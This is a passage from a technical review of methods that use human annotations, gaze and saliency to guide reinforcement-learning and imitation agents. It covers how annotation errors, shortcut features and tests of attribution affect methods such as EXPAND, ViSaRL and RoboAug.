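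Testing whether the agent brakes because of the stop sign requires two separate changes to the scene. If someone removes the sign and leaves the billboard, the agent should drive on. If they remove the billboard and leave the sign, it should still brake. Both tests are needed because an agent that brakes only when it sees both objects would pass only the first, and an agent that brakes for either object would pass only the second.

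Even an agent that passes both tests may drive badly. It could brake because of the sign but do so too late.

### EXPAND's attribution test

In the 2020 workshop version of the EXPAND paper, Guan and colleagues tested whether the boxes made the agent rely more on the marked objects. They used SARFA, which computes saliency separately for each action and gives a region a high score only if it matters for that action and not for the others.

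In the basket game, suppose that blurring the apple lowers the Q-value of "right" from 1.00 to 0.60 and leaves "left" and "stay" unchanged. The apple then has a high SARFA score for "right". If the blur lowered all three Q-values by 0.40, the score would be low, because the agent's preferences among the three actions would not change.

Guan and colleagues computed this score for the objects that the simulated trainer's rules marked in Pixel-Taxi and Pong. They averaged it over the actions judged good and subtracted the average over the actions judged bad:

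$$S_F = \frac{1}{|A_g|}\sum_{(s,a)\,\text{good}} \text{SARFA}(s,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A_b|}\sum_{(s,a)\,\text{bad}} \text{SARFA}(s,a).$$

Here $|A_g|$ and $|A_b|$ are the numbers of good and bad actions. If the average is 0.5 for good actions and 0.1 for bad ones, the result is 0.4. Because of the subtraction, the result is high only if the marked objects support the agent's good actions more than its bad ones, so sensitivity to those objects isn't enough.

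In both games, this score rose faster for agents that learned from boxes. Guan and colleagues caution that no theory guarantees a strong link between a higher saliency score and better performance.

The result is encouraging, but part of it may reflect faster learning. Any agent that learns to play Pong well has to base its good moves on the ball, and EXPAND learned to play well sooner. Comparing agents with equal game scores, instead of equal amounts of training, would show whether the boxes affect what the agent relies on beyond speeding up learning.

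The test also covers only the marked regions. An agent that relies on both the stop sign and the billboard could do well on it, although EXPAND's main purpose is to stop the agent from using the billboard. Blurring the unmarked regions would be too easy a test, because EXPAND trains the network to ignore that blurring. A better test would move the other passengers in Pixel-Taxi and check whether the taxi still drives to the right passenger. The workshop paper reports no such test.

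### Changing the background

Liang and colleagues trained ViSaRL in the ordinary versions of four DeepMind Control tasks, then tested it with changes that shouldn't matter, either random colours or a video in the background, using the easy setting of each test. They report average returns 19% higher than the baselines' with random colours and 35% higher with video. The baselines were CURL, which learns image features by contrastive learning, and RAD, which trains on altered images, such as cropped or recoloured ones. The table shows the average returns for two of the tasks, making a two-legged body walk and swinging up a pole on a cart.

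| Task | Background | CURL | RAD | ViSaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | Random colours | 645 ± 55 | 636 ± 33 | 823 ± 55 |
| Walker Walk | Video | 572 ± 121 | 595 ± 85 | 756 ± 42 |
| Cartpole Swing | Random colours | 668 ± 74 | 763 ± 29 | 870 ± 21 |
| Cartpole Swing | Video | 418 ± 72 | 434 ± 58 | 730 ± 32 |

The published figures support the size of these gains. If we take the better baseline in each task and add up the four tasks, ViSaRL's return is 19% higher with random colours and 38% higher with video. ViSaRL also lost less when the background became harder. Its total return was 14% lower with video than with random colours, compared with 25% for CURL and 27% for RAD. Since ViSaRL led by only 4% in the unchanged tasks, most of its advantage here must come from coping better with the new backgrounds.

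It is less clear that the human clicks were responsible. Neither baseline used ViSaRL's pretrained transformer, and Liang and colleagues don't report how the same transformer did in this test without saliency. They also trained the saliency predictor on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. That training could have helped the predictor find the same objects under new colours, whatever the annotators clicked on.

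The test shows that the agent's movements depend fairly little on the background, but not that they depend on the parts of the scene that people marked. For example, a walker that repeated a fixed sequence of steps would ignore both the background and its own legs.

### Why a saliency map is weak evidence

Computing a saliency map would be easier than altering the scene, but the map may not support the conclusion people draw from it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers where researchers had used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. In all 46, the researchers took bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

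Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations in games they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through the wall. One agent's saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested it had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when they moved it sideways. Instead, its brightness depended on the tunnel's position, even when they also moved the ball and paddle.

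In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map stayed almost the same. The map correctly showed that the display mattered, but not how the agent used it or how badly a change would affect play. Marks from human trainers should prevent this kind of dependence, since few trainers would put a box around the score.

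The third explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies to avoid them. Closer enemies seemed brighter to a person watching the maps. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04.

These experiments show that a plausible explanation of this kind can easily fail, but not how often, because they used only one learning algorithm and two games. Nikulin and colleagues' Seaquest example, in which the agent's attention moved to the oxygen bar before the submarine rose, has the same weakness. Confirming that the agent surfaced because of the bar would require changing the bar without changing the oxygen supply.

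Atrey and colleagues also object to how many of these maps are computed. Blurring part of an image or covering it with grey creates a picture that the game could never produce, and a network's response to such a picture may mean little. This affects EXPAND's attribution test, because EXPAND's agents train on partly blurred images while agents trained without boxes never see any. Some of the difference in SARFA scores could therefore come from EXPAND's agents being more familiar with blur.

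Changing the game itself avoids unnatural images, but the change has to be precise. If a tester moves a billboard in front of the stop sign, the billboard also hides the sign, so if the agent then fails to brake, the test doesn't show which object it was relying on. Moving the billboard along an empty stretch of road doesn't change the meaning of the scene. Atrey and colleagues recommend using a saliency map to form a hypothesis about what the agent has learned and how this affects its behaviour, then testing the hypothesis with changes of this kind.

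### Combining maps with tests of behaviour

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, largely accept this criticism and try to make saliency maps more reliable. They quantify attention by adding up the saliency of each object over a fixed set of images. They repeat the measurement during training, and because the images stay the same, any change must come from the network. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, check the main results with other saliency methods, and test the agents' behaviour. They agree that attention measurements alone can't show whether the agent uses a feature.

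Beylier and colleagues compared four learning algorithms in Breakout, with ten agents each. Two kinds of deep Q-network ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while A2C and PPO had about 20% there. When they changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-networks lost almost all of their score during parts of training, while A2C and PPO hardly lost any. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four.

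This is much better evidence than a map alone, because the behavioural test confirmed a weakness that the maps had identified. The four algorithms differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't prove that attention to the bricks caused the fragility. However, changing the score and wall did no harm, which rules out a general sensitivity to altered pixels.

The result also suggests that boxes can show an agent which object matters but not which of its properties matter. A trainer might reasonably box the bricks, because the player has to hit them. EXPAND leaves everything inside a box unaltered, so its losses would not stop a Q-network from depending on the bricks' colour. An agent that did so would fail when the colour changed, even if its saliency map matched the human marks perfectly.

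Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. In 100 trials per agent, the agent could go for either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention during training, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. However, agents trained with the unrewarded ball kept paying some attention to it and sometimes went for it. This would be a good task for testing human marks, because a trainer could box only the rewarded ball and researchers could count how often the agent still chased the other one.

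Their third test is less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a screen. When the buttons stayed in the same place, the agents relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm paid significantly more attention to the buttons. This suggests the first group had memorised where to reach, but the published comparison is between separately trained groups. Moving the buttons for the first group after training would have tested that explanation directly.

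With both this method and human marks, someone must decide in advance what counts as an object. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that relationships such as distance and speed are harder to label. A trainer drawing boxes has the same difficulty.

### Whether human attention is the right target

Even if an agent's choices depend on what people mark, people and agents may need different information. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared PPO agents' saliency maps with predicted human gaze in six Atari games. The average correlation rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it. The predicted gaze maps had a correlation of 0.56 with where people actually looked.

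The agents' game scores rose as their maps became more like human gaze, with an average correlation of 0.81. Guo and colleagues take this as a reason to use human attention to guide agents early in training. But scores and similarity to human gaze both tend to increase during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. None of these agents learned from human gaze, so the study can't show that making an agent's attention more like a human's would improve its play.

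Just before agents lost a life in Montezuma's Revenge, their attention was less like human gaze than usual. In one example, the agent's map missed an enemy that a person would have looked at. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' attention was more like human gaze than usual just before they lost a life. A Ms. Pac-Man agent's map highlighted the approaching ghost, as human gaze would, but the agent ran into it anyway. Marks could help with the first kind of mistake, but to avoid the second kind, the agent needs to learn which way to move.

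Agents may also have good reasons to use information that people rarely look at. Guo and colleagues trained agents with different discount factors and found that those that gave later rewards more weight attended more to objects with long-term effects, such as the number of lives in Breakout and the oxygen bar in Seaquest. People can remember these and check them only now and then. In Seaquest, though, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 shifted attention to nearby threats, as in human play, and raised the score by 15%, so attending less to the oxygen bar was evidently no disadvantage there.

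Because people can attend to something without looking at it, Guo and colleagues argue that a training loss should encourage attention to the places people look at, without penalising attention elsewhere. They used a measure with roughly this property, the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the share of human attention on region $i$ and $p_i$ is the agent's share. Let a person divide their attention equally between the apple and the basket. An agent that divides its attention equally between the apple, the basket and the bird gets a divergence of 0.41. An agent that puts 95% on the apple and 5% on the basket gets 0.83, so neglecting the basket costs twice as much as watching the bird. Extra attention still costs something, because the shares have to add up to 1.

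Such a loss is sensible for gaze, but it would do little to prevent shortcuts. An agent could attend to both the stop sign and the billboard and still brake for either. EXPAND's invariance loss penalises any use of unmarked regions, including the billboard. Deliberate marks justify this stricter rule better than gaze does, because a trainer can box something they noticed without looking straight at it.

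Krauss and Yairi's experiments show that masking image features according to human gaze can lower an agent's score considerably. On a scale where a random player gets 0 and an agent without a mask gets 1, agents with gaze masks averaged 0.52, while agents with masks inferred from people's actions averaged 1.10. Both kinds of mask let through 16% of the image features on average. Agents with the reverse of the inferred masks, which removed the features that seemed to matter most to people, averaged 0.68.

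The result of 1.10 was not significantly better than no mask (p = 0.24), so the experiment doesn't establish that human attention helps. It does show that the inferred masks kept most of what the agents needed, and that selecting features by gaze alone removed much of it. Krauss and Yairi note that gaze might work better as an extra input or a softer mask.

They also found that people's actions were predictable from fewer features than a trained agent's. When they removed the same share of features, prediction accuracy fell about twice as much for the agent as for people, although the difference varied widely between games. A trainer who marks only the features they would need could therefore leave out some that the agent uses to play well.

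## Annotation errors, human effort and substitutes for the annotator

Trainers also forget to mark relevant regions or mark irrelevant ones. The damage depends on how the training method uses the marks. If the method treats every unmarked region as irrelevant, a missed region can teach the agent to ignore something it needs.

### Six kinds of error

The table shows how each mistake affects EXPAND, which blurs unmarked regions, and an alignment loss based on mean squared error.

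| Error | Example in the basket game | Effect of blurring | Effect of an alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant object left unmarked | No box around the apple | Trains the agent to ignore the apple | Lowers the apple's saliency |
| Irrelevant object marked | A box around the bird | Leaves any reliance on the bird uncorrected | Raises the bird's saliency |
| Loose box | The apple's box includes a lot of sky | Leaves more of the background sharp | Raises the sky's saliency |
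| Bad timing | The program copies a box to a frame where the apple was elsewhere | Blurs the apple and keeps an empty patch sharp | Lowers the apple's saliency and raises the patch's |
| Disagreement between people | One trainer boxes the timer and another doesn't | Discourages use of the timer in some frames only | Sets opposite targets for similar frames |
| Tracker mistake | The box jumps from the apple to the bird | Blurs the apple and keeps the bird sharp | Lowers the apple's saliency and raises the bird's |

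Timing errors grow quickly when objects move. Suppose a ball moves 2 pixels per frame and the trainer draws a 10-pixel-wide box around it. If the program copies the box to earlier frames without moving it, the ball is outside the box within three frames. EXPAND's window can hold 36 frames, so most of the copies would blur the ball. A tracker prevents this as long as it follows the right object.

### Why a missing box does more harm than an extra one

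Suppose an agent plays the basket game correctly. When the apple is on the left, its Q-values are 1.00 for "left", 0.80 for "stay" and 0.60 for "right". When the apple is on the right, the values for "left" and "right" are swapped. The trainer draws a box around the basket in both states but forgets the apple.

If the blur erases the apple, the two blurred copies look the same, so the network has to give them the same Q-values. The best compromise, such as 0.80 for every action, leaves an invariance loss of 0.133 in each state. To reduce the loss further, the network has to make its Q-values for the two original images more alike, so they depend less on where the apple is.

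The judgements on the copies can be misleading too. Suppose the trainer correctly judged "right" to be bad when the apple was on the left, and "left" to be bad when it was on the right. The blurred copies of these two states look the same, so both judgements apply to the same picture. The network can satisfy both by ranking "stay" first, although staying was not the best move in either state.

One forgotten box will probably do little damage, because the agent still learns from rewards and from judgements of the sharp images, and the invariance loss has a low weight. But correct boxes in other frames don't directly cancel the mistake, because EXPAND has no loss that encourages the agent to use a marked region. If the trainer forgets the apple in one frame out of ten, a tenth of the annotated frames discourage the agent from using it, and the rest only leave it sharp.

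An extra box around the bird has a milder effect. The bird stays sharp in every copy, so the invariance loss doesn't penalize the agent for relying on it. If the trainer boxes the whole frame, the copies are identical to the original, the invariance loss is zero, and the agent learns from the judgements alone, with twice their usual weight. Marking too much therefore wastes the trainer's effort. A judgement with no boxes would make the program blur the whole frame. Guan and colleagues tested a similar but stronger blur as a control, and it made learning worse in some tasks, so marking too little can leave the agent worse off than learning from judgements alone.

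An alignment loss doesn't have this asymmetry. If the trainer boxes the bird, the bird's target becomes 1 and the loss trains the agent to attend to it, so an extra box can create a new shortcut. In methods that mask the agent's input, a missing mark can hide the apple while the agent is playing.

*Saliency Learning* (2019), a method for text classifiers, constrains only the words that people mark. It penalises the model if a marked word counts against the correct answer. Annotators can therefore skip words or whole examples without harming training, but such a loss wouldn't stop an agent from using the billboard.

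### How a forgotten feature produces a false preference

An annotator who forgets to mention a feature can do similar damage to a reward model. Peng and colleagues' method swaps any unmentioned feature between the two examples and keeps the original label.

Suppose a person values two features equally, with a weight of 1 each. They prefer (2, 4) to (1, 0) because the rewards are 6 and 1, but they mention only the first feature. The program then swaps the second feature's values between the two options and records that (2, 0) is better than (1, 4). This is false because, under the person's weights, the rewards are 2 and 5.

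The false pair strongly affects training. With the person's true weights, the total loss on the two pairs is 3.06. With a weight of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, it is 0.63. Whatever the weight of the first feature, the loss is lowest when the second has a weight of 0. Training therefore pushes the second feature's weight to 0, although that feature accounted for four of the five points that separated the original examples.

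If the person had mentioned only the second feature, the swap would have recorded that (1, 4) is better than (2, 0), which is true. When a person forgets one feature, the new label is false only if that feature contributed more to the choice than the mentioned features did. But even a true label pushes the forgotten feature's weight towards zero. When a person forgets several features, their combined effect can outweigh the one they mentioned. For example, if the mentioned feature contributes 3 points to the choice and two forgotten features contribute 2 each, swapping either forgotten feature alone gives a true label, but swapping both gives a false one.

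Mentioning too many features is safer. If the person mentions both features when only the first matters, the program makes no swap and learns from the original comparison alone.

### Loose boxes

In the four-pixel example used earlier for alignment losses, the trainer boxed the apple and the basket, and the mean squared error was 0.405. Suppose a looser box also includes the sky. The sky's target rises from 0 to 1, while its saliency is only 0.1, so the error rises to 0.605. The agent now has to attend to empty sky to reduce the added error.

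Researchers in medical imaging face the same problem, because a radiologist's box often contains more healthy than diseased tissue. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) warns that requiring a saliency map to fill the box would teach the model to spread its evidence over healthy regions. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) keeps only the stronger half of the saliency map and penalises whatever falls outside the boxes, so the model can concentrate on a small part of a box without penalty.

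*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) tested image classifiers trained with increasingly coarse boxes. Performance fell steadily with an L1 loss, which compares the saliency map with the box pixel by pixel, but was essentially unaffected when models were trained to increase the share of saliency inside the box. *Saliency-R1* rewards the same kind of share, so it should also tolerate loose boxes fairly well. However, no loss of this type helps if the box includes the shortcut. For example, if the box around an apple also contains a bird, a classifier or agent can put all of its saliency on the bird and still get a perfect score.

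### What deliberate errors cost

*HaPRL* (2026) provides the most direct test in reinforcement learning. It trains a vision-language model to search images for the answer to a question. The method records where people dwell and hover as they search, and a second model uses these traces to judge the search. The traces show how a person solved the problem, so they are closer to gaze than to marks that explain a judgement. The table shows how the agent's average score changed when the researchers altered or removed the traces.

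| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human traces, correctly matched to questions | 44.26 |
| Human traces with 10% of events perturbed | 41.74 |
| Judge without human traces | 36.41 |
| Reward for the outcome only | 33.98 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.36 |
| Human traces matched to the wrong questions | 28.63 |

With traces from the wrong questions, the agent did worse than before reinforcement learning. Wrong information about relevance can evidently be worse than none, as the analysis of EXPAND's losses suggests. Perturbing 10% of the events lowered the score by 2.5 points, about a quarter of the 10.3 points that the full method gained over the outcome reward.

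Random errors like these may not imitate people's mistakes well. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) tests an image classifier by adding random noise to every pixel of the maps that guide it. This noise partly averages out over a large object, but an annotator who forgets an object leaves all of its pixels out of the mask, and one who thinks the object is irrelevant will leave it out every time.

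The same paper also illustrates that a mismatch between marks and saliency maps can come from the map rather than the annotator. When the researchers replaced their usual saliency method with SmoothGrad, accuracy on one set of unfamiliar images rose from 39.0% to 44.5%. They attribute such improvements to less noisy maps. An alignment loss could therefore penalise an agent for noise in its saliency map even when the annotator's boxes are perfect.

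### Three graduate students and half an hour

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND with three graduate students, who trained agents to play Enduro for at most 30 minutes. Over three runs per method, EXPAND reached a higher score with 2,026 judgements accompanied by boxes than the agent without boxes did with 2,405 judgements. This is encouraging, because EXPAND received 16% fewer judgements and the boxes came from people. But three runs are too few to rule out chance, and graduate students briefed by the researchers may be more careful than ordinary users.

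The study also allows a rough estimate of how much time marking adds. If the students used the full half hour with both methods, they took 0.89 seconds per judgement with marks and 0.75 seconds without, an increase of about 19%. In Pixel-Taxi, EXPAND would save the trainer time as long as the increase stayed below about a third, but the students worked on a different game and used a detector that proposed the objects.

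It is also unclear how many separate decisions the students made. If the reported totals include the copies that EXPAND makes for earlier frames, 2,026 marked judgements would need only about 56 key presses at 36 frames per window.

Even if the figure of 2,026 is taken at face value, the simulated trainer gave nearly 15 times as much feedback in Pixel-Taxi, a different game, where it made roughly 30,000 marked judgements. The human study therefore can't show whether people would stay accurate long enough to provide as much feedback as EXPAND used there.

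Guan and colleagues didn't measure how many of the students' boxes were wrong or how often the students would have agreed with each other. They could have compared the boxes with those produced by the hand-written rules they already had for Enduro, or had two students mark the same replay. The students mainly deselected objects instead of drawing boxes, so their most common mistake was probably leaving an irrelevant object marked. EXPAND's success here is therefore little evidence of how well it handles missing boxes.

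*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), which studies a different kind of feedback, suggests that people and simulated trainers can disagree often. People gave 400 labels to an agent's movements in about 20 minutes, and their labels differed from a simulated trainer's 30% of the time. One reason was that the simulated trainer rejected movements that ended just outside a target region, while people often accepted them. The annotators were among the paper's authors and knew the task well, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the gap.

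These labels don't mark anything in an image, but hand-written rules for boxes could be too strict in the same way. Peng and colleagues' findings on effort are mixed and also concern features instead of boxes, so they don't settle how much work marking adds.

### Softer labels and corrections

Label smoothing treats each recorded preference as probably right, for example 90% likely, instead of certain. This keeps a wrong label from pushing the reward model to extremes. It doesn't correct the false swap, because it softens the labels of the original and swapped pairs equally, so the loss is still lowest when the forgotten feature has a weight of 0.

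Giving the swapped pair less weight than the original works better in that example. With a weight of 0.1, the person's true reward has a loss of 0.31 and the reward that ignores the second feature has a loss of 0.34, so the true reward now fits better. But the same weight would undo the benefit in Peng and colleagues' mushroom example, where the second feature really was irrelevant. There, the candidate reward that relies on the irrelevant feature would have a loss of 0.08, and the correct one, which ignores it, would have a loss of 0.14. No single weight favours the correct reward in both examples, because the weight must be above 0.42 in the mushroom example and below about 0.11 in the false-swap example.

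The program can't tell the two cases apart from the descriptions, because the person mentions one feature and omits the other in both. A later answer sometimes exposes the mistake. If the person later prefers (1, 4) to (2, 0), this contradicts the swapped pair, and the program could ask whether the second feature mattered. The overview *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) suggests this kind of remedy, in which the machine identifies suspicious examples and lets the user correct them. For "good" and "bad" judgements, *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes a related method, CANDERE-COACH, which filters out unreliable feedback before it reaches the agent. Neither remedy catches an omission that the person makes consistently.

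Soft masks apply the idea of partial weights to images. The program could give a mask value of 0.5, rather than 0 or 1, to the pixels of an object that a detector found but the trainer didn't mark. The object would then appear in the blurred copy as an equal mix of its sharp and blurred versions. A small apple that would otherwise keep 5% of its contrast would keep about 52%, so the agent could still see it. However, training would also put less pressure on the agent to ignore objects that the trainer left out on purpose.

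Combining annotations from several people can also reduce errors. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes MAGI, a method that aligns an image classifier with masks from more than one person. For EXPAND, keeping everything that anyone marked would make sense, since missing boxes are the worse error. Suppose each of three trainers independently misses the apple 10% of the time and wrongly marks the bird 10% of the time. Their combined boxes would miss the apple in only 0.1% of frames but include the bird in 27%. A majority vote would reduce each error to 2.8%, which suits an alignment loss better. In practice, people tend to overlook the same things, so the gains would be smaller, and three annotators cost three times as much.

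Asking people to correct proposed objects is probably the most practical option because it reduces both work and omissions, but it depends on how good the detector is. If the detector misses the apple and the trainer doesn't notice, the apple goes unmarked even though the trainer judged every proposed object correctly.

Asking for fewer marks also saves effort. In the tests of coarse boxes on image classifiers, boxes on 1% of the images moved the saliency maps significantly towards the marked regions, and boxes on 10% did about as well as boxes on all of them. These tests measured the position of the maps, not an agent's performance. The 2022 overview also proposes asking for an explanation only when a label isn't enough, and describes this area as "completely unexplored".

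### Marks from a vision-language model

*AutoFocus-IL*, an imitation-learning method, replaces the annotator with a vision-language model. The model takes 25 frames from a demonstration, summarises the task and lists the objects that might appear. A detector then finds those objects in every frame. Each time the set of visible objects changes, the model receives the frame and the expert's action, and selects the objects that matter for that action. If the model flags something important as missing, the detector searches again. During training, a loss penalises the agent's network for responding to anything outside the regions containing the selected objects.

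In the resulting maps, each object gets a soft-edged spot, and the spots from the previous four frames remain, with older spots fainter. If the detector misses a stationary car for one frame, the centre of the car's spot keeps 64% of its usual brightness before the map is rescaled. The table compares simulator driving scores for imitation without saliency and imitation with each of the two kinds of map.

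| Routes | No saliency | Maps from single frames | Maps that fade over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 47.8 | 49.8 | 62.4 |
| New | 12.2 | 16.0 | 30.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the fading. This fits the view that missing marks do a lot of harm, since the older spots fill gaps the detector leaves. But the faded maps may also help because they cover a wider area and show where objects have been.

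*AutoFocus-IL* also scored about two points higher than the best method based on human gaze. With standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8 points, that lead could easily be chance, but matching gaze-based methods without an eye tracker is still useful. On a real robot arm, the method succeeded in 28 of 40 trials, compared with 8 of 40 for ordinary imitation. The gap was widest when irrelevant objects cluttered the background (13 of 20 versus 1 of 20).

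The paper describes this as requiring no human effort, but the detector couldn't find the robot's gripper, so the researchers had to fine-tune another detector to find it. The model also picks the important objects only once for each stretch of frames. If a pedestrian already in view steps onto the crossing, the set of objects doesn't change, and the program may keep treating the pedestrian as unimportant. EXPAND has the same timing problem when it copies boxes.

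Scores kept rising until about 75% of the frames had saliency maps, whereas 10% was enough for image classifiers. The difference may arise because what matters on the road changes from moment to moment. Annotating that many frames by hand would take a great deal of work, which is a good reason to automate it.

This method would be harder to use in reinforcement learning. The vision-language model infers the task from expert demonstrations, but an untrained agent moves almost at random, so someone would have to specify the task for the model.

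### Attention learned from returns

*Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reinforcement learning agent without any marks from an annotator. The agent learns where to look by comparing situations that appear similar but have different returns (the total reward of an episode). If two views of a table look almost the same and only one leads to success, whatever differs between them probably matters.

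The agent has a movable spot of attention with five adjustable numbers, two for its position and three for its shape. The program multiplies the image features by this spot. For a stored view, the anchor, it finds the 16 most similar views and picks one with a higher return and one with a lower return. It then trains the spot with the loss

$$\max\left(0,\; D(z_a, z_+) - D(z_a, z_-) + \alpha\right),$$

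where $z_a$, $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the features of the anchor, the higher-return view and the lower-return view after the program has applied the spot. $D$ is the distance between two sets of features, and $\alpha$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the spot is on an empty part of the table, where the distances are 0.10 and 0.12. The loss is 0.18. If the spot moves to the object the robot has to push and the distances become 0.05 and 0.35, the loss is zero.

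In the best of their simulated robot tasks, Lee and colleagues' agent reached a 50% success rate in about 40% of the steps an ordinary agent needed. In two easy tasks, the comparison of returns added little. In one harder task, the agent needed 53% of the ordinary agent's steps but 80% of its time, because the extra calculations slow each step. The results come from three runs per method.

The method needs episodes with different returns to compare, but nearly all early episodes in Pixel-Taxi end without a reward. A person, by contrast, could mark the right passenger from the first replay.

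Returns also can't correct a shortcut that works throughout training. If every stop sign has a billboard beside it, both objects indicate when braking increases the return, so the agent could learn to attend to either. Beylier and colleagues found that rewards can lead agents to adopt strategies their designers didn't intend and matching patterns of attention. A method that learns attention from the same rewards would tend to reinforce such a strategy.

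### One annotation for a whole task

*RoboAug* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human annotator but requires bounding boxes on only one frame per task. A detector proposes objects at the start of each remaining demonstration, and a vision model matches them to the annotated ones. A tracker then follows the matched objects through the rest of the frames. RoboAug is also an imitation learning method, so the demonstrations already contain the right actions.

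The program uses the resulting mask $M$ to put the robot and the relevant objects on a new, computer-generated background:

$$I_{\text{aug}} = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot I_{\text{bg}}.$$

This is EXPAND's working formula with a new background $I_{\text{bg}}$ in place of the blur. The new background changes the scene much more than blurring does, so the robot can't rely on a large unmarked object that would still be recognizable after blurring. A second loss trains the network to represent the same object similarly across images.

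Wang and colleagues tested three robots with new backgrounds, new lighting and distracting objects combined. Their method's success rates were 67%, 47% and 60%, compared with 42%, 31% and 34% for the strongest alternative. These rates measure the whole method, including the generated backgrounds and the second loss, so they don't isolate the value of the annotation.

A separate object detection test is more informative about the annotation. Detectors given only text descriptions of buns scored barely above 0.10 out of 1, while matching against annotated reference images scored 0.87. A single example can evidently convey what a bun looks like in this camera's images much better than the word does.

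To test the detectors, Wang and colleagues had people draw 366,835 boxes on 73,749 frames from 33 tasks. Their method would need only 33 annotated frames for the same tasks, one for each. But a mistake in one of those frames can affect all of the task's roughly 230 demonstrations. If the annotator forgets to mark the bowl into which the robot should put an apple, the program may replace the bowl with background in every demonstration, and the robot would then learn to release the apple over an empty table. Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure in earlier methods, where detection errors taught robots to grasp empty space.

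### What only a person can supply

In *HaPRL*, the judge without human traces raised the score by 2.4 points over the outcome reward, and adding the traces raised it by another 7.9, which suggests how much a substitute can miss. The substitute in *AutoFocus-IL* compared much more favourably with gaze, possibly because the objects that matter for driving are common knowledge, whereas an efficient way to search a particular image is not.

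A vision-language model can supply the fact that drivers stop at stop signs, even if the training scenes never show the signs without billboards, but it has no comparable information about what one particular person wants. Suppose someone prefers the clip in which a robot takes the long way round a table, because an heirloom vase stands near the edge. The model might attribute the detour to a chair, and returns can't correct this if the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The owner can show that the vase was the reason by drawing one box around it.
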